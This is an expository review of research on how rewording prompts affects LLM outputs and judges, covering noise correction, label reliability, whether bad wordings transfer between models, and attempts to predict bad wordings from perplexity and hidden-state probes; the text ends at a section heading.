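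Haase and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each one 100 times. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and a program counted them.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
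| Repeat runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The choice of prompt therefore greatly affects how original the replies are but has very little effect on how many ideas they contain. A study that ran each prompt once and counted ideas would mostly have been comparing noise. But the originality figure overstates the effect of rewording, because five of the ten prompts add something new, such as a creative persona or a worked example. Only four make minor changes to the basic prompt's phrasing, format, order or spelling.

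A worst-case figure needs its own correction for noise, because selecting the worst results also selects results that were low by chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show how to make this correction in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before exam questions and measured how far accuracy fell on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. They ran each question 20 times without the padding and 20 times with it, spread over ten different strings.

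To estimate the fall that chance alone would produce, they resampled the unpadded answers, split them into groups as though each came from a separate condition, and applied the same formula. They then subtracted the result from the measured fall. The remaining fall for gpt-5.5 was 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, while its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53 points on the worst tenth of GPQA.

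Padding differs from rewording, so these numbers don't carry over to paraphrases, though the method would. A tester could run the original wording of each request 220 times, split the answers into eleven groups of 20, and take the lowest group average. The difference between that average and the lowest average among eleven different wordings, each run 20 times, would estimate how much of the drop the wording causes.

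The clearest separation of wording from noise comes from *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which gave 25 judge models 880 items to assess, each under two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge also saw the identical instruction again. The measure is how often a judge's two verdicts agree across the rewording, minus how often they agree on a repeat. The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example, and the average for all judges that were consistent enough on repeats to compare.

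| Task | Haiku 4.5, same words | Haiku 4.5, reworded | Average change, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 100.0% | 95.6% | −5.7 points |
| How coherent is a summary, from 1 to 5? | 99.8% | 79.2% | −18.1 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 99.0% | 93.0% | −3.4 points |
| Which response is better? | 96.5% | 89.6% | −4.5 points |

Rewording a prompt changes verdicts more than repeating it does. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 2 points as the smallest meaningful change. For relevance and preference, the evidence does not establish a change larger than that once they account for similarities between judges from the same company. Much of the effect on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives judges more neighbouring grades to move between. The coherence loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the scale into two grades.

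No independent reviewer checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement. The judges also chose from short lists of answers, so the results are weak evidence of how far rewording changes an essay or a story.

Noise can hide an effect of wording as well as imitate one. Let p_k be the probability that a judge gives answer k under the first instruction, and q_k the same under the second. Two runs of the first instruction agree with probability Σp_k², two runs of the second with probability Σq_k², and one run of each with probability Σp_k q_k. Taking the average of the first two away from the third gives the measure:

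`expected change in agreement = −½ · Σ (p_k − q_k)²`

Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 55% under one instruction and 45% under the other. If it samples its answers, the formula gives a change of only 1 point. If it always returns the more probable answer, it says "yes" under the first instruction and "no" under the second, so the change is 100 points, even though the underlying probability shifts by the same 10 points.

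Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this happen with Haiku 4.5. When they ran it through an agent harness that did not let them set the sampling temperature, agreement on repeated coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had not become any more consistent. They set aside every result where repeat agreement was below 90%.

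*Compared to What?* (2026) measured the effect of edits to medical prompts against the effects of rerunning the same prompt and of ordinary paraphrasing. Some edits changed the models' answers more than rerunning did, but no more than harmless paraphrasing did.

### Stable on repeats, different when reworded

A model that answers consistently when a prompt is repeated may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes with borderline evidence and asked for the 20 most likely to be true findings. Each prompt was run ten times at temperature 0 (near-greedy decoding), and each model gave nearly identical lists when the same prompt was repeated.

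Riasat then compared each model's gene lists across two versions of the prompt, dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For lists of 20 genes, these correspond to 17, 3 and 20 shared genes. Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt cannot explain Gemini's change.

The two prompts give different instructions. One is to use both the size of each gene's change and the statistical evidence for it, and the other is to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat describes the prompts as semantically equivalent but concedes that the difference in emphasis may shift the criteria. A careful analyst would also pick different genes for the two, so Gemini's new list may be a correct response to a new instruction.

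Claude's unchanged list deserves more suspicion, especially because Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table when it answered another ranking prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts differences between rewordings as an effect of wording only if the rewordings keep the same task or grading rubric, answer format and scoring method, and this pair does not.

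### Unreliable labels and the limits on prediction

Noise in the scores also affects any study that tries to predict bad wordings. Such a study uses each wording's measured score as a label, the thing that the predictor has to get right. Label reliability is the share of the variance in those labels that comes from real differences between wordings:

`reliability = V_wording / (V_wording + V_repeat / n)`

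Here V_wording is the variance of the wordings' true success rates, V_repeat is the variance of a single run, and n is the number of runs per wording. If the true success rates of one request's wordings average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect of wording is large, with a true gap of about 30 points between the best and worst of eleven wordings. V_wording is then 0.01 and V_repeat averages 0.15, so a single run per wording gives a reliability of 0.01 ÷ 0.16, or 0.06. This means about 94% of the variance in the labels is noise.

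The attenuation formula from classical measurement theory gives the consequence. If two measurements have independent errors, then

`measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)`

The correlation between a predictor and the labels cannot exceed the square root of the labels' reliability, even if the predictor's own values contain no error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with anything else cannot exceed 0.63. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the same limit to work out how well any model could predict its human ratings. The limit is lower when both sets of values are noisy, as when a researcher compares how two models rank the same wordings.

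| Runs per wording | Label reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor | Highest correlation between two models with identical true rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Even if each wording affected two models' performance by exactly the same amount, a study with one run per wording could report almost no agreement between them.

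The same limit applies to a predictor that only picks the better of two wordings. If one wording succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%, a single run of each shows a difference only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. The better wording gives the right answer in 79% of those cases, so a predictor that always picked the better wording would score 79%. For wordings that succeed 85% and 75% of the time, it would score 65%.

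A graded score can hold more information per run than a right-or-wrong mark, and the bottle experiment lets us estimate how much. Within one model, real differences between prompts account for about 48.5 of the 59.1 points of variance in originality, so a single run has a reliability of 0.82. For the number of ideas, the reliability is only 0.31. The reliability of win rates might fall inside or outside that range, which comes from prompts that differed by more than their wording.

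RobustAlpacaEval uses a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which limits its reliability in a way that extra requests cannot fix. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how reliably benchmarks compare systems when one model judges the answers. For AlpacaEval 2, the estimate levels off at about 0.71 however many items are added, because the judge's leanings towards particular systems do not average out. Adding a second judge helps more than adding items, and two judges with 30 items are as reliable as one judge with 153. These estimates are for comparing different systems, and a judge might be more or less consistent when comparing one model's answers to reworded requests.

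Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero only if the errors in the two variables are independent. When the same runs supply both the predictor and the label, the two share random errors, which can raise the correlation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much the padding would change its accuracy. The correlation was 0.66 when they computed both quantities from the same runs and 0.21 when they used separate runs.

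Cao and colleagues then used their win rates as labels to test whether different models share their worst wordings and whether anything predicts those wordings. The first test lacks a control that would be easy to add, the overlap between a model's worst wordings on one run and its worst wordings on the next. If a request's eleven wordings were all equally good, the same one would rank worst on both runs only about one time in eleven.

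## Is a bad wording bad for every model?

If the same wordings were bad for every model, a tester could find them once, on a cheap model, and everyone else could avoid them. Cao and colleagues checked whether their seven models had the same worst wording, whether all eleven wordings ranked alike across models, and whether wording mattered on the same requests. They concluded that the worst wordings are mostly specific to each model.

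The paper gives no chance level for any of the three measures, and the first two also depend on how many models are compared. Correcting for chance changes some of the findings.

### Sharing the single worst wording

Let B_j(x, k) be the k wordings of request x on which model j scores lowest, and let B_j(D, k) collect these wordings over the whole set of requests D. The overlap rate is the share of these places that every model in the group fills with the same wording:

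`overlap = |∩ over j of B_j(D, k)| / (k · |D|)`

With k = 1, this measure is the share of requests on which all the models have the same worst wording. It was 2% for the three Llama models, 13% for the two Gemma models and close to zero for all seven models together. With k = 2, it was below 10% for Llama and below 20% for Gemma.

If two models ranked the eleven wordings of each request at random, they would have the same worst wording on about one request in eleven. Each further model multiplies this chance by 1/11, so the chance level for m models is (1/11)^(m−1), or (k/11)^(m−1) for the worst k wordings.

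| Models | Same worst wording | By chance | Overlap of the worst two | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3) | 2% | 0.8% | below 10% | 3.3% |
| Gemma (2) | 13% | 9.1% | below 20% | 18.2% |

These percentages come from about 100 requests. If the rankings were random, Llama would have two or more shared worst wordings about one time in five, and Gemma would have 13 or more about one time in eight. We can therefore conclude little about the Gemma family from its higher percentage, because a group of two models agrees by chance far more often than a group of three.

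The overlap rate is also strict, since one model with a different worst wording removes a request from the count. Suppose one wording of each request really were the worst for all seven models, and each model's measured scores identified it half the time. The scores of all seven would identify it on only 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, of requests. Scores this noisy would therefore produce a rate near zero even if every model had the same worst wording.

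### Agreement on the whole ranking

The second test uses all eleven positions. Each of m models ranks the n wordings of a request, and R_i is the sum of the ranks that wording i receives. Kendall's W, the measure that Mizrahi and colleagues used to compare rankings of models, here compares rankings of wordings:

`W = 12 · Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m² · (n³ − n))`

R̄ is the average of the rank sums. If the ranking is the same for every model, the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out exactly, all the sums are equal and W is 0.

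A few random rankings seldom cancel out exactly, however, so their average W is 1/m and not 0. For two models that is 0.5. A simple conversion removes this dependence on m by turning W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones:

`average rank correlation = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)`

| Models | W | W for random rankings | Average rank correlation |
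|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3 sizes) | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Gemma (2 sizes) | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Cao and colleagues describe consistency as moderate within the two families and significantly lower across all models. They suggest that Gemma's slightly higher figure may come from its having only two sizes, but they don't apply this point to the other rows. After the conversion, removing the Llama and Gemma pairs from the all-model average leaves 17 pairs of models from different families, with an average correlation of about 0.10. The two Gemma models agree no better than these pairs, and Llama's 0.16 is a little higher.

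The Llama models may therefore resemble one another slightly, but most of the difference between 0.443 and 0.238 arises because one figure covers three models and the other covers seven.

The paper's verbal labels are misleading for the same reason. The paper counts any W of 0.5 or more as strong agreement, and 64% of requests reach that level for Gemma, but two random rankings would reach it about half the time.

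The agreement across all seven models is weak, but an average of 0.11 over so many requests would almost never occur by chance. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two models with a rank correlation of 0.11 agree on which of two wordings is better about 54% of the time. A developer who screened wordings on one of these models to protect users of another would therefore do little better than choosing at random.

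The models agreed more on some requests than the average suggests. W across all seven models was 0.3 or more on 21 requests (about 22%), while random rankings would produce about two such requests. On those 21, some wordings do seem to be worse for models in general. One possible reason is that some paraphrases slightly change the question, as "email topic" arguably did in the spam example. Such a paraphrase could hurt any model that reads it correctly.

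These conversions assume that few wordings tie. Win rates are graded, so exact ties should be rare, but the weaker models have many scores near zero. If the analysis program broke ties by list order, two models with tied scores would appear to agree. The published shares are consistent with 100 requests for Gemma but only 94 for all seven models, so a few requests apparently dropped out of the larger comparison, perhaps because scores were tied or missing.

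### Requests where wording matters

The third test leaves aside which wording is worst and looks at which requests are sensitive. Cao and colleagues call a request sensitive for a model if the gap between its best and worst scores exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. For two models with sensitive sets S_1 and S_2, they compute the intersection over union:

`IoU = |S_1 ∩ S_2| / |S_1 ∪ S_2|`

The average over all pairs of models in a group was higher within the Llama and Gemma families than across families, and it was below 0.2 for the group of all seven models. It fell steadily as the threshold rose, which the paper takes as a sign that a model's most sensitive requests are often specific to that model.

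Some of that fall occurs because a higher threshold leaves fewer sensitive requests, which lowers the expected IoU even if models differ no more on the extreme requests than on the mild ones. If a share p of requests is sensitive for each of two models, and the two sets are unrelated, the expected IoU is about p / (2 − p). That is 0.33 when half the requests are sensitive, 0.20 when a third are, and 0.05 when a tenth are. Without the share of sensitive requests for each model, it is unclear whether an IoU below 0.2 is above or below chance.

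Unlike the first two measures, this one averages over pairs of models, so adding models does not automatically lower it. The higher overlap within families is therefore better evidence of resemblance than the raw values of W. But models with wider gaps have more sensitive requests, and two models with many such requests will overlap more by chance.

Based on the three tests, Cao and colleagues judged that features independent of the model were unlikely to identify the worst wordings, and they did not analyse sentence length, syntax or word choice. That judgement was premature, because a feature could have a small, consistent effect on every model even if the models ranked the eleven wordings mostly differently. Other work does find linguistic features whose importance is similar across models.

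### Noise or real differences?

Models may agree weakly on how wordings rank because they respond differently to the same words, or because they respond similarly but noise in the scores changes the rankings. The less reliable the scores are, the more of the disagreement noise could explain.

If two models' scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. The table applies this formula to the 0.11 for all seven models. It is exact only for ordinary correlations, so the results for ranks are approximate.

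| Reliability of one model's scores | True correlation implied by a measured 0.11 |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.82 | 0.14 |

In the bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, the reliability of a single run was 0.31 for the number of ideas and 0.82 for their originality. If the reliability of win rates falls in that range, the models' true preferences are only modestly related. If win rates are much noisier, the models could share nearly all their bad wordings without this being visible in the figures.

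Shared errors would have the opposite effect. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and also judged the models' responses. If it wrote a new reference answer for every wording, an unusually good one would lower all seven models' scores on that wording. The rankings would then agree a little, even if the wording had not made any model's response worse.

Repeat runs would separate these cases. A tester would run every wording at least twice on every model, then compare the correlation between runs of the same model with the correlation between runs of different models. If the correlations were 0.15 within a model and 0.11 between models, most of the real differences between wordings would be shared across models, and the rankings would be mostly noise. If they were 0.8 and 0.11, the bad wordings would be specific to each model. Using fresh reference answers for each run would remove the shared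 error.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, using deletions instead of rewordings. They asked whether researchers can study an open model and apply the results to a closed one. They gave eleven models true-or-false questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured how much each removal shifted the model's probabilities between the two answers.

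Two runs of GPT-4o on the same prompts gave shifts that correlated at 0.95. Across the 55 pairs of different models, the median squared correlation was 0.451, or a correlation of about 0.67. The closest pair, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, reached about 0.91, almost as high as the two GPT-4o runs. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 reached about 0.75.

Noise explains little of the disagreement between models in this experiment, and closely related models respond similarly. But deleting a sentence removes information, which should affect any competent model in much the same way. Rewording should not change the answer, so there is less reason to expect it to affect models alike.

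Averaging over repeats also reduces noise. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had six models score articles under 58 prompts, averaging ten scores for each article and prompt. It measured how well each prompt's scores tracked a gold standard, then compared these results between models. The correlations between models were mostly weak. Chance is a less convincing explanation here than for the win rates because each result uses so many scores, although similar prompts can still be hard to rank after ten runs. Some prompts also encouraged fractional scores, which goes beyond rewording.

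Vera Zúñiga's *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) removes noise by using a measure with no sampling and no right answer. A model sees only two tokens, its most probable next token is added, the two-token window moves along by one, and the process repeats. The measure is the share of 96 random starting pairs from which the model ends up repeating one token forever. Placing the same nine-token extract from a table of contents before the window raised this share from 0.21 to 0.98 for one small model and from 0.33 to 1.00 for another. For the other four models, the share fell almost to zero, in one case from 0.56.

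The six models therefore respond differently to the same text, and the differences do not come from randomness. These results are only loosely linked to answer quality, because the models have at most about 3 billion parameters, random token pairs do not resemble a user's request, and the measured effect disappears in four of the six models when the window grows to 16 tokens.

Vera Zúñiga also cites earlier reports of poor agreement between models. One of them, a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, compared different orders of the worked examples in a prompt. The rankings of these orders for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion correlated at only 0.05.

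### Templates that work for one model only

Evidence from before RobustAlpacaEval supports the same conclusion, but it concerns the layout of a prompt. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) studied classification tasks in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before the item to classify. The templates varied in their labels, such as "input:" and "sentiment:", and in the spacing between parts. The study ran 30 random templates on 19 models and compared each pair of models by the overlap between their ten best templates.

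The intersection over union exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models on any of the four datasets, even within a single family. Two lists of ten must share at least seven templates to pass that threshold. Two random lists would share about 3.3 and score 0.2, so many pairs may score well above chance without counting as successful transfer.

The best templates for a given model also changed when Voronov and colleagues changed how they read its answer. They compared taking the most probable label, correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels, and choosing the label that makes the text most probable. Averaged over the 19 models, the overlap between two methods' ten best templates ranged from 0.23 to 0.54, depending on the dataset and the methods. Adding more solved examples also changed the ranking. Poor transfer between models may thus come partly from unstable rankings within each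 model.

Voronov and colleagues preferred to compare the top ten templates because a rank correlation over all 30 can rise when models agree about the poor ones. The correlations were higher than the overlaps, though still far from perfect. For studying the worst prompt, agreement about poor templates is what matters, and models may agree more about those than about good ones.

No label or separator in the prompt templates was consistently bad enough to exclude, and some supposedly bad parts combined into the best template. The answer phrase "It was …" ranked highest for Llama 2 70B but among the worst for Falcon 40B when both models were scored by their most probable label.

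### Prompts tuned on one model and tried on another

Newer evidence comes mostly from prompt optimisation, in which software searches for a prompt that raises a model's score without changing the model. Researchers then give the best prompt it finds to other models.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tried each model's best prompt for solving chess puzzles on other models. All eight models started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The paper applied six optimisation methods to improve it for each model, using 559 puzzles for the search and another 559 for testing. One model's best prompt was the original instruction, so seven prompts were left to try, each on the seven other models.

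Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a model that chooses from a list of legal moves and writes no text, improved all seven other models, by between 0.18 percentage points (one puzzle out of 559) and 3.10. The largest gain raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than any prompt tuned on DeepSeek itself had achieved on average. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that had gained the most from its own prompt, made five of the other seven models worse.

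Chance alone would have given about 24 gains and 24 losses, so the prompts carried over somewhat more often than not. But the 49 results are not independent, because one good prompt supplies seven of them. Lesort and colleagues also chose each model's prompt by its best single run on the test puzzles, which inflates the prompt's score on its own model and makes a disappointing result on other models more likely.

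Chlenski and colleagues ran a larger exchange of prompts among eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They tuned a system prompt for each model on a test of whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tried it on the other ten models with 400 questions. On average, using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4%, and giving model A's prompt to model B had a different effect from giving B's to A. About 90% of the predictions were the same as under the receiving model's original prompt.

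They also gave ten system prompts to all eleven models and tested whether each prompt shifted the models' answers on the same questions. The average squared correlation between two models' shifts was 0.092, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it was 0.095, even though their predictions under a shared prompt agreed at 0.84. This test is similar to the sensitive-request test, and the models' shifts again had little in common.

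The hosted models make that figure harder to interpret, because their providers return scores for only the most probable tokens. On this type of test, 13.5% to 51% of a hosted model's label scores were missing, and the researchers filled in a low value. The same substitution on their true-or-false questions sharply reduced the measured agreement between models.

*PMPO* (2025), a paper on an optimisation method, reports how prompts tuned on one size of Qwen2.5 model performed on other sizes. The task was Navigate, in which the model must decide whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point.

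| Model answering | Prompt tuned on 0.5B | Prompt tuned on 14B | Prompt tuned on 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

The 14B and 32B models did almost as well with each other's prompts as with their own. The 14B model lost nearly five points with the 0.5B model's prompt, and the 0.5B model lost eight with the 14B model's. *PMPO* concludes that prompts work best on the model they came from, but the 0.5B model did just as well with the 32B model's prompt as with its own. Three prompts are too few to show whether prompts rank in the same order across the model family.

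Studies also disagree about how well prompts from large models transfer to other models. *PMPO* reports that prompts tuned on large models often do badly on small ones, which may struggle with long instructions. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts written by larger models often helped many other models, while those written by smaller models sometimes did harm. The two results are consistent only if a large model's prompt is good in general but can be too long or complex for the weakest models.

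An optimised prompt is a poor guide to the worst wording. It usually adds advice, format rules or solved examples, so it isn't equivalent to the prompt it replaces. The best chess prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were on average 78% examples by length. When such a prompt fails to help another model, it may still be no worse than an ordinary prompt. Optimisers also search for the best prompt, which could differ between models even if the worst one is the same.

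To test directly whether a bad wording carries over between models, a tester could use one set of runs on model A to pick each request's worst wording, then run that wording several more times on A and several times on model B. The new runs on A would show how much of the original drop was real. The tester could compare B's score with B's average over all eleven wordings. If B lost about as much as A did on its new runs, testers could use a cheap model to find bad wordings for an expensive one. If B lost nothing, users could avoid a bad wording's effect by switching models, but testers would have to search for bad wordings on each model separately.

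## Can a model's internal signals reveal its worst wording in advance?

If bad wordings are mostly specific to one model, any warning has to come from that model. Before it begins its answer, the model assigns a probability to each token of the prompt and computes a vector for each token at every layer, known as a hidden state. If these values could predict bad wordings, a tester could feed in eleven wordings and drop the one most likely to do badly, without generating and judging eleven answers.

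Cao and colleagues tested four signals on RobustAlpacaEval: two based on token probabilities, one on hidden states, and one on the model's stated preference. They concluded that identifying the worst wording in advance is very hard, even with access to the model. Some of their tests support that conclusion much better than others.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

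`perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1)) )`

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed that a prompt works better the more familiar its language is to the model. They first searched for their prompts in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for the AG News task appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity.

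They wrote a few prompts for each task by hand, then made more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into other languages and back. This gave roughly 90 to 180 prompts per task. They averaged each prompt's perplexity and accuracy over 1,000 inputs. The table shows the correlation between the two for the largest OPT model and for Bloom, an open multilingual model. A negative number means that less surprising prompts tended to do better.

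| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| GLUE Cola (grammar) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Tweet Offensive | +0.18 | −0.20 |

These are task-level results, and each point rests on 1,000 inputs, so noise between repeated measurements matters little. The pattern is real but uneven. In a separate word-translation task, part of it came from punctuation, because prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better scores. For OPT 175B, the correlations were weaker among those prompts (−0.28 to −0.38) than among all prompts (−0.44 to −0.48).

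The practical gain was small. Choosing the three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the average handwritten prompt by an average of 1.8 accuracy points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. The gain on Newspop was about 10 points for each model, and without that dataset the averages fall to about 0.3 and 1.0. On AG News, the method lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points.

Gonen and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that perplexity can identify wordings that are bad for one particular model. The prompts with the lowest perplexity, which are those closest to ordinary English, were mostly the same for OPT 175B and Bloom, but the most accurate prompts were mostly different. On average, the two models shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts and only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts.

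Cao and colleagues correlated perplexity with win rate separately for each request, across its eleven wordings. For the Llama models, about 45% of the correlations had an absolute value below 0.3, and positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. Results for the Gemma and Mistral models were similar.

Eleven points often produce a sizeable correlation by chance. If perplexity and win rate were unrelated, about 63% of the correlations would be weaker than 0.3, about 32% would fall between 0.3 and 0.6, and about 5% would exceed 0.6. In fact, 45% were weaker than 0.3, and with about 100 requests, chance would seldom move that share more than ten points from 63%. Noise in the win rates can't explain the difference, because it is unrelated to perplexity.

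So higher perplexity, or a correlated property such as length, probably helps on some requests and hurts on others. An unexpected word might be a clumsy synonym in one request and the precise term in another. A tester who doesn't know in advance which applies can't use perplexity to predict the worst wording.

The measured correlations split almost evenly between positive and negative, which counts against a consistent true correlation of −0.3 hidden by noisy labels, unless the win rates are extremely noisy. With a true correlation of −0.3 on every request, about 73% of the measured correlations would be negative if half of the variance in win rates recurred on a second run, and about 61% would be if only a tenth recurred. This is the best supported of the four negative results.

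Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, also found perplexity unreliable on yes-or-no logic questions. They built 24,000 questions from 24 logical forms and scored models by the share of probability they gave to the right answer. Across ten open models, lower perplexity went with better scores on the questions whose answer was yes. The correlation was statistically significant but only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

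Wang and Shi then replaced the content with invented words, as in "Lucille is sweeping prandates". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but scores stayed level for a good share of the logical forms. Perplexity does not distinguish between text that is ungrammatical, odd in meaning or merely rare, and Wang and Shi suggest that these kinds of text may affect a model differently.

The form of the sentences mattered far more. "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" is logically equivalent to "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book." If John isn't reading, either sentence implies that Jane is watching a show. Mistral's 8x7B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.963 on questions built from the "or" sentence, but 0.023 on this argument built from the "if" sentence.

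Most of the study compares different questions rather than wordings of one request, so beyond that example it provides little evidence about within-request prediction. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) has the same limit. Its maths problems with lower perplexity had higher pass rates, but easier problems may simply use more familiar text.

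### The least expected words

A prompt can be ordinary apart from one odd word, such as "topic" in the spam request. Perplexity averages over all the tokens and so dilutes that word. Min-K% probability keeps only the least expected k% of the tokens and averages their log-probabilities:

`Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))`

The sum runs over the E tokens with the lowest probabilities. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the measure for a different purpose, to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Its premise is that text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few very improbable words.

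For example, if every token in a 40-token prompt has a probability of 0.1, replacing one with a token whose probability is 0.0001 raises perplexity only from 10 to 11.9. With k set to 5%, the measure covers the two least likely tokens and falls from −2.3 to −5.8.

Cao and colleagues found weak positive correlations between this measure and win rates, none of them statistically significant. The familiarity idea predicts a positive correlation, since a higher value means a less surprising prompt. The result rules out a strong signal, but either a weak true effect or chance could explain it, and noise in the labels makes any true effect look smaller.

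### Hidden states

Hidden states contain much more information than token probabilities. Cao and colleagues first examined them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the prompts' hidden states along the top two directions and coloured each point by how its wording ranked among the wordings of the same request. Good and bad wordings did not separate in any of the six open models.

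That plot would probably look the same even if the hidden states contained the information. It shows only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and for prompts about spam, TikTok keywords and a five-year-old's story, those directions probably reflect subject matter. A difference between two phrasings of one request could lie in any of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out.

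A probe can search all the directions. Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network with three layers to read the hidden state of a prompt in Llama-2-7B-chat and return a score r. They trained it on pairs of wordings of the same request, one of which had the higher win rate, to minimise

`loss = −E[ log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ) ]`

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the probe gives the better wording a much higher score. Developers use the same loss to train models that predict which of two answers people will prefer.

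They split the data in two ways, each time using three parts for training and one for testing. One split divided the wordings of each request, so the probe was tested on new wordings of requests it had trained on. The other divided the requests, so the test requests were new to it. The probe's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ordered correctly, stayed near 50% under both splits.

The probe had very little training data. The benchmark has about 100 requests, and splitting it by request leaves about 75 for training. These have about 825 wordings, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each Llama-2-7B hidden state. The 75 requests yield over 4,000 pairs of wordings, but the pairs reuse the same 825 wordings and a single win rate for each.

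Noisy labels also put a ceiling on the accuracy, as they do on correlations. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a predictor that always knew which wording was truly better would match the measured order in this share of pairs:

`accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π`

The table gives this ceiling for several values of label reliability. The last column covers only the pair with the highest and lowest measured scores for each request, where noise is less likely to have reversed the order.

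| Label reliability | Ceiling, all pairs | Ceiling, best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.31 | 69% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.82 | 86% | over 99% |

A moderately useful probe would score far below these ceilings. If its scores had a correlation of 0.3 with the wordings' true quality and the reliability were 0.31, it would order about 55% of pairs correctly. With 25 test requests, chance alone can move the accuracy by almost 5 points either way, so this probe would be hard to tell from a useless one. The near-chance result shows that 825 wordings were not enough to train a good predictor, but it is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

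Probes do work for other predictions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. However, the predictions span different programming tasks, so the probe can also use differences in difficulty between them.

### Distance from the original wording

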